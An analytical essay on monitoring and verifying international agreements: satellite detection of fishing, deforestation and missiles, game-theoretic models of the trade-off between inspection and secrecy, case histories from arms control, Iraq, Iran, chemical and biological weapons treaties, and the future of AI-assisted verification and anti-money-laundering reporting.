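Satellites can detect activity as small as that of a single boat at sea or a single farm in a forest. Many large vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio, and some governments require trackers, but a captain who wants to fish illegally can switch the equipment off. Radar satellites can still detect the boat, even at night or through cloud, because metal hulls reflect radar strongly.

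*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) used AI models to analyze about two million gigabytes of satellite images from 2017 to 2021, covering the coastal waters where most industrial activity takes place. One set of models found vessels and estimated whether they were fishing, and the researchers compared the results with the vessels' public radio broadcasts. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the broadcasts, compared with 21–30% of transport and energy vessels.

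An untracked boat may be fishing legally, because many countries don't make every fishing boat broadcast its position publicly, and some collect positions through private systems that the researchers could not use. Two 2025 studies in *Science* looked at protected areas to get closer to actual violations. Raynor and colleagues examined 1,380 areas that ban industrial fishing and found about one-ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometre as in unprotected coastal waters. Seguin and colleagues included coastal areas with weaker rules. They found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of them, and about two-thirds of those vessels were untracked.

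Strict fishing bans may work, but governments also tend to put them where few people wanted to fish in the first place, and comparing vessel counts can't fully separate the two explanations for low counts. Radar reveals little about individuals. It shows a boat as a few bright pixels, with no name or faces, so a patrol or port official has to identify the crew.

Brazil offers better evidence of cause and effect. Since 2004 its space agency has run DETER, which frequently alerts the environmental police to forest clearing in the Amazon. Analysts have largely read the satellite images by eye. Officers then visit the site and can issue fines, seize equipment and ban the use of the land. Officials can often trace a DETER alert, unlike a methane alert, to an individual by comparing its location with a register of rural properties.

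Annual clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012. Crop prices, new reserves and restrictions on credit also changed in those years, so the fall alone is weak evidence that satellite monitoring worked. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) used cloud cover to separate the effect of enforcement from these other causes. When clouds hid a municipality from the satellites, officers received fewer alerts and issued fewer fines there, for reasons unrelated to farming, and clearing was higher the following year. From this pattern, the economists estimated that increasing enforcement by half reduces clearing by about a quarter, and they found no sign that the clearing moved to neighbouring areas.

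The estimate covers alerts and policing together. Clearing rose again to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021, when the satellites were still working but the government had weakened enforcement. By 2025 it was below 6,000. Farmers may also have adapted to the satellites. DETER originally missed clearings under 25 hectares, and small clearings made up a growing share of the total after it began. INPE, the space agency, has since switched to sharper images.

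### Counting missiles from orbit

Arms control treaties relied on satellites long before environmental agreements did. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the first limits on their long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors, so the negotiators limited things that satellites could count. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, and set no limit on warheads. Each side promised not to hide launchers deliberately or interfere with the other's “national technical means”, the treaty's term for satellites and similar intelligence equipment.

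SALT II, signed in 1979, also limited missiles with several warheads, which look much like other missiles from above. The negotiators solved this with a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both countries observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025).

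Morić and Korda want to revive this approach. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Russia opposes a return to on-site inspections. Morić and Korda propose keeping the treaty's limits and verifying them by *cooperative technical means*, in which each country helps the other monitor it by satellite. An inspecting government would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as the satellite passed. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough to read from orbit. The host would take the cover off a missile's nose so that the other side could count the warheads. The host could also lay metal chains across the roads to a warhead store, and radar satellite images would show if a truck had moved them.

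The proposal is strongest on launchers. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produces over 1,000 cubic metres of earth, and civilian analysts found hundreds of new Chinese silos within two months in 2021. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and requires cranes and support vehicles, so satellites that pass overhead more often than that should catch it. Morić and Korda also cite a January 2025 assessment in which the US government concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits, although inspections had stopped years earlier. This is encouraging, but it offers little evidence about small violations, and American analysts were drawing on a decade of data exchanges and visits.

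Satellites are much less useful for judging what is inside things. In one commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only protective seals. Military satellite images are sharper, with a resolution of 10 centimetres or better compared with about 30 for most good commercial ones, but a government may not want to reveal them as evidence. An inflatable decoy might fool either kind of satellite. No satellite can determine whether an object on top of a missile is a nuclear warhead or a dummy, so counting these objects gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Morić and Korda accept that detection would at first be less likely than with inspections, but they hope it would eventually become almost as likely. That seems reasonable for silos and bombers, but optimistic for warheads in storage.

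On-site inspections also have gaps. Under New START, a Russian base had an hour to lock down after an inspection was announced, which was often long enough to drive mobile launchers away. But if a government stopped letting inspectors into its silos, that would be a warning sign.

In the proposal, AI would do the routine work of counting and classifying bombers in radar images, which can be taken in any weather. It would then direct a sharper camera to read the bombers' codes when the sky clears. It would also look for unusual traffic around warhead storage sites. Morić and Korda demonstrate the aircraft counting with 2020 images of one Russian air base, Dyagilevo, but a treaty would need much more than that.

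The methane model was trained on more than 5,000 real plumes. There are only dozens of strategic bombers, and even fewer examples of a country secretly loading a missile, so the parties would have to supply images of their own equipment in different seasons and positions. They would also have to let the system record normal maintenance for long enough to detect anything abnormal. A government might paint or cover a launcher to confuse the software, a problem that doesn't arise with methane plumes, so the developers would have to test the model against decoys. The accused country would also need to be able to check the evidence. Commercial images and a jointly tested model would help, since neither side is likely to accept an accusation based on the other's secret algorithm.

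These satellites would mostly be used to watch soldiers, but they would also photograph everyone else they pass over. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an adult takes up one or two pixels. At 10 centimetres, an adult takes up closer to ten, which is enough to count the people in a yard but not to recognise them.

### What stays out of sight

The most obvious gap in satellite monitoring is small violations. According to UNEP, methane satellites can detect leaks down to about 100 kilograms an hour, but many instruments detect only far larger ones. When researchers at Stanford released methane at known rates, the MARS model detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour, but only five of thirteen between 0.75 and 2 tonnes. Most of the satellites also pass over at around midday, so they will usually miss a short release at night. Better sensors will detect smaller leaks, but also smaller farms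 and boats, so the monitoring will cover more people who have little to do with the problem the agreement was meant to solve.

Most of these methods cannot detect what happens under a roof, although indoor activity sometimes leaves traces outside. CFC-11 escaped from the foam factories, and trucks leave tracks near a weapons store. But distant instruments may be unable to distinguish a small biological laboratory from a hospital or a brewery.

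When an activity is allowed in some cases and forbidden in others, even accurate readings may not show whether anyone broke a rule. A permitted release of methane looks the same from orbit as a forbidden one, and an untracked boat may have a licence. Someone has to compare the image with permits and company records, or ask the operator.

Purely digital activity is the hardest to monitor from a distance. As in the Arden example, a satellite can find a large data centre but can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted chatbot. It also can't detect an engineer copying the finished model to a drive and taking it home.

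## What on-site inspections reveal besides compliance

An inspector inside the Arden data centre could read the job logs, check serial numbers against the chip inventory and ask the engineer what was on the drive, none of which a satellite can do. The same visit would show how the company connects its chips and how often they fail, which competitors would pay to know. It would also show which government agencies rent time on the chips and where the guards stand, which an air force planning to bomb the building would want to know.

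Inspections can also reveal a country's weakness. Between the world wars, France insisted that any limits on armies and air forces come with inspections, to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The British Admiralty objected in 1932 that inspectors might see how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop trusting the guarantee once they saw the stocks. The powers ended up limiting large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats this as one instance of the transparency-security trade-off and models when the trade-off rules out a deal.

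### A floor and a ceiling

In the model, one state (call it the host) could secretly build new weapons, and another (the monitor) wants to prevent it. Under a deal, the host stays unarmed and perhaps admits inspectors. In return, the monitor gives it better terms in whatever they are quarrelling about. In every period the host can keep the deal or try to arm, and it keeps the deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

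| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth today, as a fraction slightly below 1 |
| λ | The chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period |
| τ | The detection probability: the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded |
| k | What one attempt costs the host |
| S | What the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the monitor can offer as a reward |
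| W | What the host can expect once it has the new weapons |
| V | What the host can expect if the monitor catches and punishes it |

(In the inspection game earlier, λ stood for the chance that an inspection exposes a violation. Here it describes the cheater's speed.)

The right-hand side is the host's incentive to make an attempt, which costs k and has a chance λ of raising the host from V to W. The left-hand side is what the host puts at risk. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because Coe and Vaynman assume that finished weapons become known at once, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices it.

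With δ = 0.95, k = 0.1, S = 4 and W − V = 10, the monitor needs a detection probability of at least 0.14 if an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 0.61 if the chance is 30%. A host that can arm three times as fast therefore requires a detection probability more than four times as high. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The ceiling exists because the monitor can break the deal too. If inspections teach it enough about the host's defences, attacking may pay better than keeping its word. Write M for what the monitor can expect from a conflict once its inspectors have been inside, and C for what the host can expect if it expels them, tries to arm and fails. A deal is possible only if

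1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute over all future periods, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left-hand side is the sum of what the monitor could get by attacking with what it has learned and what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If that sum is larger than 20, no division of the stakes will satisfy both.

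In the same example, if W is 16 and V and C are both 6, the monitor expects 10 from a conflict without help from inspectors. Inspections can raise that figure to about 13.1 before the deal collapses when λ = 0.1, but only to about 11.1 when λ = 0.3. Faster arming therefore calls for closer inspection, but it also reduces how much inspections can reveal before the deal collapses.

Leaks also raise the minimum detection probability required. Suppose inspections raise the monitor's prospects in a conflict from 10 to 13 and cut the host's from 6 to 4. Avoiding the conflict then saves less (S falls from 4 to 3), and the host gains more by arming because its prospects are worse (W − V rises from 10 to 12). At λ = 0.1, the required detection probability rises from 0.14 to 0.29.

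Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing besides compliance, some detection probability below 1 would always be enough for a deal, however great the temptation to arm. This assumes that periods are short, so an attempt to arm rarely succeeds before the monitor can react. In the example, no detection probability is high enough for a deal once λ passes 0.41.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, and that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because the monitor might punish a host that had complied. Ignoring false alarms seems fair for a few human inspectors at a missile base, but it leaves out most of the difficulty of monitoring with software that checks a million records.

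How quickly inspections reach the ceiling depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors can check the production ban at a small number of large plants, many of them civilian. Turning the material into weapons involves small, quick jobs that a state could do on almost any military base and pass off as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to visit many bases and would see everything else there. Countries with a free press and privately owned plants also have less to lose from inspections, because outsiders already know much of what an inspector would see.

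### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of early 1963 failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union were four inspections a year apart. The United States had first asked for about twenty and had come down to seven. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had hinted three would be enough, and he felt cheated when they asked for more.

Whether four more visits would have mattered depends on how many tremors the seismometers left unexplained. Suppose there were 30 a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors could not tell which. Three visits would have a 10% chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have a 23% chance. With the floor at 14%, as in the example above, seven visits would deter a test and three would not. With 15 unexplained tremors, either number of visits would be enough, and with 100, neither would. The dispute over three or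 seven visits therefore made technical sense only if the number of unexplained tremors fell within a fairly narrow range, and nobody knew whether it did.

The Soviet leadership regarded inspections as a cover for spying, which gave it a reason to keep the number low. American opponents of a ban could keep the number high by pointing to *cavity decoupling*, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground chamber. Daley describes this dispute, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. The technique was real, but how well it would work in practice depended on the rock, the digging and any other traces the work left. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility as a reason to reject the treaty, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the technique and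 the consequences of being caught. The model has a single floor that both governments know, but in 1963 each government was still arguing at home about where its own floor was.

### Missiles under inspection

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best test of the model, because the same two countries negotiated over the same missiles twice and succeeded only the second time. These missiles travelled on trucks, so satellites could not count them as they had counted silos under SALT. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. The United States then realized that it could not accept its own proposal, which would have exposed American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet inspectors. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

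In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Exposing these to inspectors might be embarrassing but would give the Americans nothing they could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaty to these two changes. They probably mattered a great deal, although Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in 1985 and had other reasons to want an agreement.

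Apart from the permanent teams at the factory gates, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On each visit to a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the host removed its nose cone so that they could count the warheads. The host could first cover each warhead to hide its shape. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, ten random choices would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Refitting a large part of an arsenal takes a long time, so λ is low and a detection rate of that kind is very useful.

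The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and they never resumed. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. His accusation may have been a pretext, but it fits the model well, because inspecting an air base is worth much more to a government that expects someone to attack the base soon.

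Few agreements have allowed inspectors this close. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines the number of verification methods, how deep inspectors can go, whether they are independent of the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, the agreement's provisions on satellites and similar national means of monitoring, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover.

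| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons, 1991) | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights, 1992) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the sea floor) | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there are large exceptions, most glaringly the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. The three highest scores belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side could demand from the other whatever it had to accept itself.

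The work came out of a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, and the researchers chose the weights, so small differences between scores mean little. The sample also contains only existing agreements, so if the trade-off mostly prevents treaties from being signed, as Coe and Vaynman argue, its main effect would not appear in these data.

### Iraq: inspectors and spies

In Iraq, only one side had to admit inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and longer-range missile programmes and to help the IAEA with the nuclear one. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him.

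UNSCOM most needed to inspect the sites that Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large and numerous enough to hide weapons work, and he slept in them. The Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes, was also in charge of his bodyguards. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites tied to his security.

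His fear had a basis. Coe and Vaynman, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to reporters that the United States had spied on Iraq under cover of the UN teams. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included buildings of the Special Security Organization.

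American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Guilty and frightened governments can both be expected to refuse inspections, so a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. A firm that kept inspectors out of its laboratory to protect a new training method would be just as hard to tell from one that was cheating.

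Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept because UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, including visits to palaces, and the United States invaded anyway. A defender of the model could reply that four months was too short to reassure anyone after a decade of concealment.

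The usual answer to fears of espionage is to have an international body carry out inspections. In principle, this removes the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because the body can tell the monitor only whether the host is complying. UNSCOM was such a body, but it depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, and the United States, which had the most to offer, was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

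### Iran and the confidential files

The designers of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran seem to have taken the trade-off seriously. Inspectors had extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants, where they were unlikely to learn much else of military value. The deal did not give them similar access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a nuclear bomb. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that easy access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later war, and that Iran might have refused a deal that required such access.

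On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July.

Iranian officials accused the IAEA of passing confidential information to Israel, including the identities of nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel killed. Iran's intelligence ministry published documents that it said came from captured Israeli files and showed the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, working with Israel. The IAEA denied the charge, and no independent investigation has confirmed it. The bombing of sites that inspectors had visited doesn't prove it either, because the locations of those sites were already public.

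The IAEA had itself stated in a May 2025 report that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential documents belonging to the agency. Iran rejected this. If the finding is right, the documents would have helped Iran learn what the inspectors suspected and where they might look next.

An accusation of spying can end inspections whether or not it is true. When the bombing began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly ten times what the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity" of uranium-235. At the end of 2025, inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites and could not confirm where the material was.

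### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the most detailed rules for letting a host hide things from inspectors. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can manage what the team sees. It may

- take confidential papers out of offices and log off computers;
- put covers over sensitive equipment and displays;
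- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
- have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

If the host hides something from inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden thing is unrelated to a violation. Suppose a drug company covers a reaction vessel because its shape would reveal a new process. The inspectors can swab the drain and run a test that shows only whether a listed chemical is present. They learn whether the vessel has made nerve agent but very little about the drug.

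The time limits also favour the host. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and the team may then have to wait up to 108 hours before it gets inside. Traces of chemicals can survive five days of cleaning, and inspectors may watch the exits while they wait, but an AI company could delete its logs in minutes.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, so the rules remain untested in the cases that matter most. Routine inspections of declared chemical plants happen all the time, and the rules for them also protect business secrets. The United States wanted more protection than the treaty gives, so its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country and allows a company to insist on a search warrant.

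Managed access works well for chemicals because the treaty lists specific substances, so an inspector can test for one and learn little else. In Arden, a host could cover the company's training data and code in the same way, but the inspectors would still have to establish whether two training runs were parts of a single run, which they can't do with a physical sample.

### The treaty with no inspectors

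The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. It prohibits holding any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't justify. This *general purpose criterion* keeps the treaty from going out of date, since it covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. It also makes inspection very hard, because a freezer full of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. An inspector would have to judge what the scientists intend by reading their notebooks and questioning them.

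Governments have resisted letting outsiders inspect their biological laboratories. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives three reasons: weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research, laboratories hold valuable proprietary technology, and staff can clean up the evidence quickly. The first and third mean inspectors need more access to detect violations, while the second makes governments less willing to grant it. Negotiators still worked for years on a protocol with binding verification, until the United States rejected it in 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) compares the convention without such a protocol to a gentleman's agreement and reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification is impossible.

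It was therefore a surprise when President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...", an idea Russia called brilliant.

Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), written by a longtime observer of the treaty's meetings, reports that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House and State Department published no plan. At a lunchtime event held by American officials in Geneva in December 2025, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in the last paragraph of his speech but did not connect it to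 AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would show that such a system worked, the officials avoided the question.

The formal negotiations continued separately. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), which collects daily reports from the talks, records broad agreement in February that the treaty's 2027 review conference should set up a group to discuss compliance and verification. The United States wanted to limit that discussion to the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. In August, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The August reports do not mention an American AI system.

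By the end of that session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, but any one country can block all of it. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that day that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance. If the session succeeds, the result will be a group to discuss verification, more than fifty years after the treaty took effect.

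AI could still help without inspectors. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) considers using it to monitor laboratory activity, classify exports and handle national reports. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial in which software compares those reports with public information such as scientific papers, patents and procurement notices. If a laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, for example, the software would flag it, an analyst would review the case, and the country would have a chance to explain.

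Software that works from public reports would be limited by its data. In 2025, 113 countries submitted annual reports, but 74 restricted theirs, leaving only 39 for the software to read. Those would come from the countries with the least to hide or the least fear of disclosure. The more a country published, the more flags it would collect, which gives governments a reason to publish less. The same trade-off therefore arises even without on-site inspections.

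### What AI does to the trade-off

AI could help with these problems, since software that gets more out of satellite images and trade records reduces the need for visits. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) accepts this but explains why AI may also make them worse. The effect of a technology depends on how much it improves what a state can learn without the other side's help, whether the parties can demonstrate control over the information collected, and whether the technology makes hiding easier or harder.

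The parties to the INF Treaty could agree on a sensor at a factory gate because both knew what it would show. Nobody can say what an AI system might work out from two years of power readings and chip failure reports, especially when it combines them with job advertisements and satellite images. The host also has to consider what future software could extract from the same files, because a monitor can store them for decades. AI could make concealment either easier or harder.

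In the model, AI raises τ for a given amount of access and also raises M. If τ grows faster, the parties can reduce access and leak less while keeping the detection they need. If M grows faster, the range between floor and ceiling shrinks and may disappear.

Daley expects the two effects to reinforce each other, so that better monitoring can leave less room for an agreement. A government that fears what AI can infer hands over less data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Better analysis makes up for some of the missing data, but it also confirms the first government's fear, so that government assumes the worst about what each request could reveal. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter verification, which requires more access and starts the cycle again.

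Daley supports this with history and reasoning because no AI agreement exists to test it on. The cycle can also work in reverse. In the INF talks, the United States asked for less access, the Soviet Union became less afraid, and the two agreed to more verification than either had ever accepted. It helped that the most important check needed only one sensor at one gate. Checking a training run would require several kinds of data, so Daley's pessimism is more convincing for AI than it would have been for missiles.

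Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they are not supposed to see is not enough. Engineers have ways to limit what such a system reveals, but Daley considers it unproven that any of them would withstand a determined state. No safeguard inside the system restricts what a government's spies can learn elsewhere.

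Daley also wants the parties to test the supposed loopholes together, with agreed assumptions and published ranges of uncertainty, so that opponents cannot invent another loophole like cavity decoupling each time agreement comes close. A precedent is the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable, so he suggests short, repeated exercises involving chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists. These could start unofficially before any government has agreed to a treaty.

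## Tracking people and firms through records and devices

Several global rules, only some of which come from treaties, already depend on watching people and firms. Banks report on their customers, elite athletes tell drug testers where they will be, fishing boats transmit their positions, and chemical companies admit inspectors. These rules are old enough to show how well such monitoring works and how it burdens people who obey them.

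| Regime | Where the rule comes from | What it collects, and from whom | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-activity reports | Non-binding international standards, written into national law | Customers' identities and odd-looking payments, from banks, casinos and similar businesses | Police, tax, regulatory and security agencies |
| Exchange of bank-account data | An international tax convention and agreements under it | Identity, balance and investment income of account holders who live abroad, from banks | The tax authority where the holder lives |
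| Athlete whereabouts | The code of a private body, which governments support under a UNESCO treaty | Overnight address and a daily one-hour slot for testing, from top athletes | Anti-doping agencies and sports federations |
| Fishing trackers | Domestic law in coastal waters, regional treaties on parts of the high seas | The boat's position, from its owner | Fisheries regulators and coastguards |
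| Chemical inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Production records and access to plants, from chemical firms | The national government and the treaty's inspectors |

### Banks that report their customers

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations for preventing it. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) notes that practically every country bases its rules on them. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list", and economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. The threat of a listing pushes governments to enforce the rules, which require banks to identify all their customers, monitor their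 payments and report anything suspicious. A bank generally may not tell the customer about a report, so an innocent person has no chance to explain.

American reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 businesses and other filers report to it. That year it received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Officials searched the database 63.9 million times, and 464 agencies have direct access to its search tool.

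Most alerts from the banks' software do not lead to a report. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, covered 19 of the group's members. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept count, investigators asked follow-up questions about a median of 4% of reports. Out of every 1,000 alerts, about 40 led to a report and one or two to a question. Screening for sanctioned people and firms had a far lower yield, with a median of one true match in 2.5 million checks.

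These figures only approximate a false-alarm rate, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and an unanswered report may still describe a crime. The banks also had an interest in showing that the work was wasteful. Even so, the pattern fits the earlier calculation with a million mostly honest activities.

The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this work. The industry and the regulator disagree about how long a single report takes. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the industry's figure as 21.41 hours and the regulator's as 1.98. Filing 4.8 million reports would take roughly 51,000 full-time workers by the industry's figure and 5,000 by the regulator's.

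The cash reports also show that a fixed threshold covers more transactions as prices rise. The $10,000 limit dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth nearly eight times as much, so a rule meant for unusually large sums now covers many ordinary customers. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, cites an analysis estimating that doubling the reporting thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicious-activity reports by only 21%.

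### Does the reporting reduce crime?

FinCEN reports that the main subject appeared in at least one filing in 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax service's criminal investigators in 2025. More than 20 million cash reports are filed each year, so many honest business owners must appear in them too. The share of investigations that began with a filing, 11.7%, is therefore more telling. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of the database, and 91% found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that police will always value more information, and FinCEN itself warns that the survey's low response rate may limit its usefulness.

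*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the lowest estimate of the policy's effect on criminal finances, at less than 0.1%. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, and compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings not definitive. Money seized is also a poor measure of deterrence, because it leaves out crimes that were prevented and criminals who were forced into more expensive ways of hiding their profits.

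*Drug Money and Bank Lending*, a study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, offers stronger evidence of cause and effect. It compares municipalities before and after the country tightened its money-laundering controls in 2008. Bank deposits fell in places with heavy drug trafficking, which suggests that the controls kept some dirty money out. But the banks that lost those deposits then lent less in other places, and small firms with no connection to drugs lost credit, investment and sales. The study does not show whether trafficking fell.

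Nobody seems to know how much crime the whole system prevents, even after half a century of American bank reporting. A new monitoring regime may not produce evidence of its own success either.

### What AI changes in bank screening

Traditional screening uses fixed rules, such as flagging several cash deposits just under $10,000. Machine learning can instead compare a payment with everything the bank knows about the customer. HSBC and Google reported in 2023 that such a system found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the old rules while raising 60% fewer alerts. Both companies had reasons to promote the system, but a gain of that kind is believable because the old rules were so crude.

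Better training data would improve software that flags suspicious transactions more than a better model would. Banks seldom learn whether their reports helped investigators, so software trained on past reports learns to flag what compliance staff found suspicious, which may have little to do with crime. If staff reported immigrants' remittances too readily, the software will too.

Cheaper screening could also produce more reports. Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones* predicts a surge over the next two to four years as AI agents take over the drafting, since a bank risks a penalty for missing a crime but very little for reporting an innocent customer. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, partly to reduce the pressure on them to close lawful customers' accounts. The proposal would also give banks credit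 for using AI effectively, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). Whether it protects innocent customers will depend on how examiners treat banks that file fewer reports.

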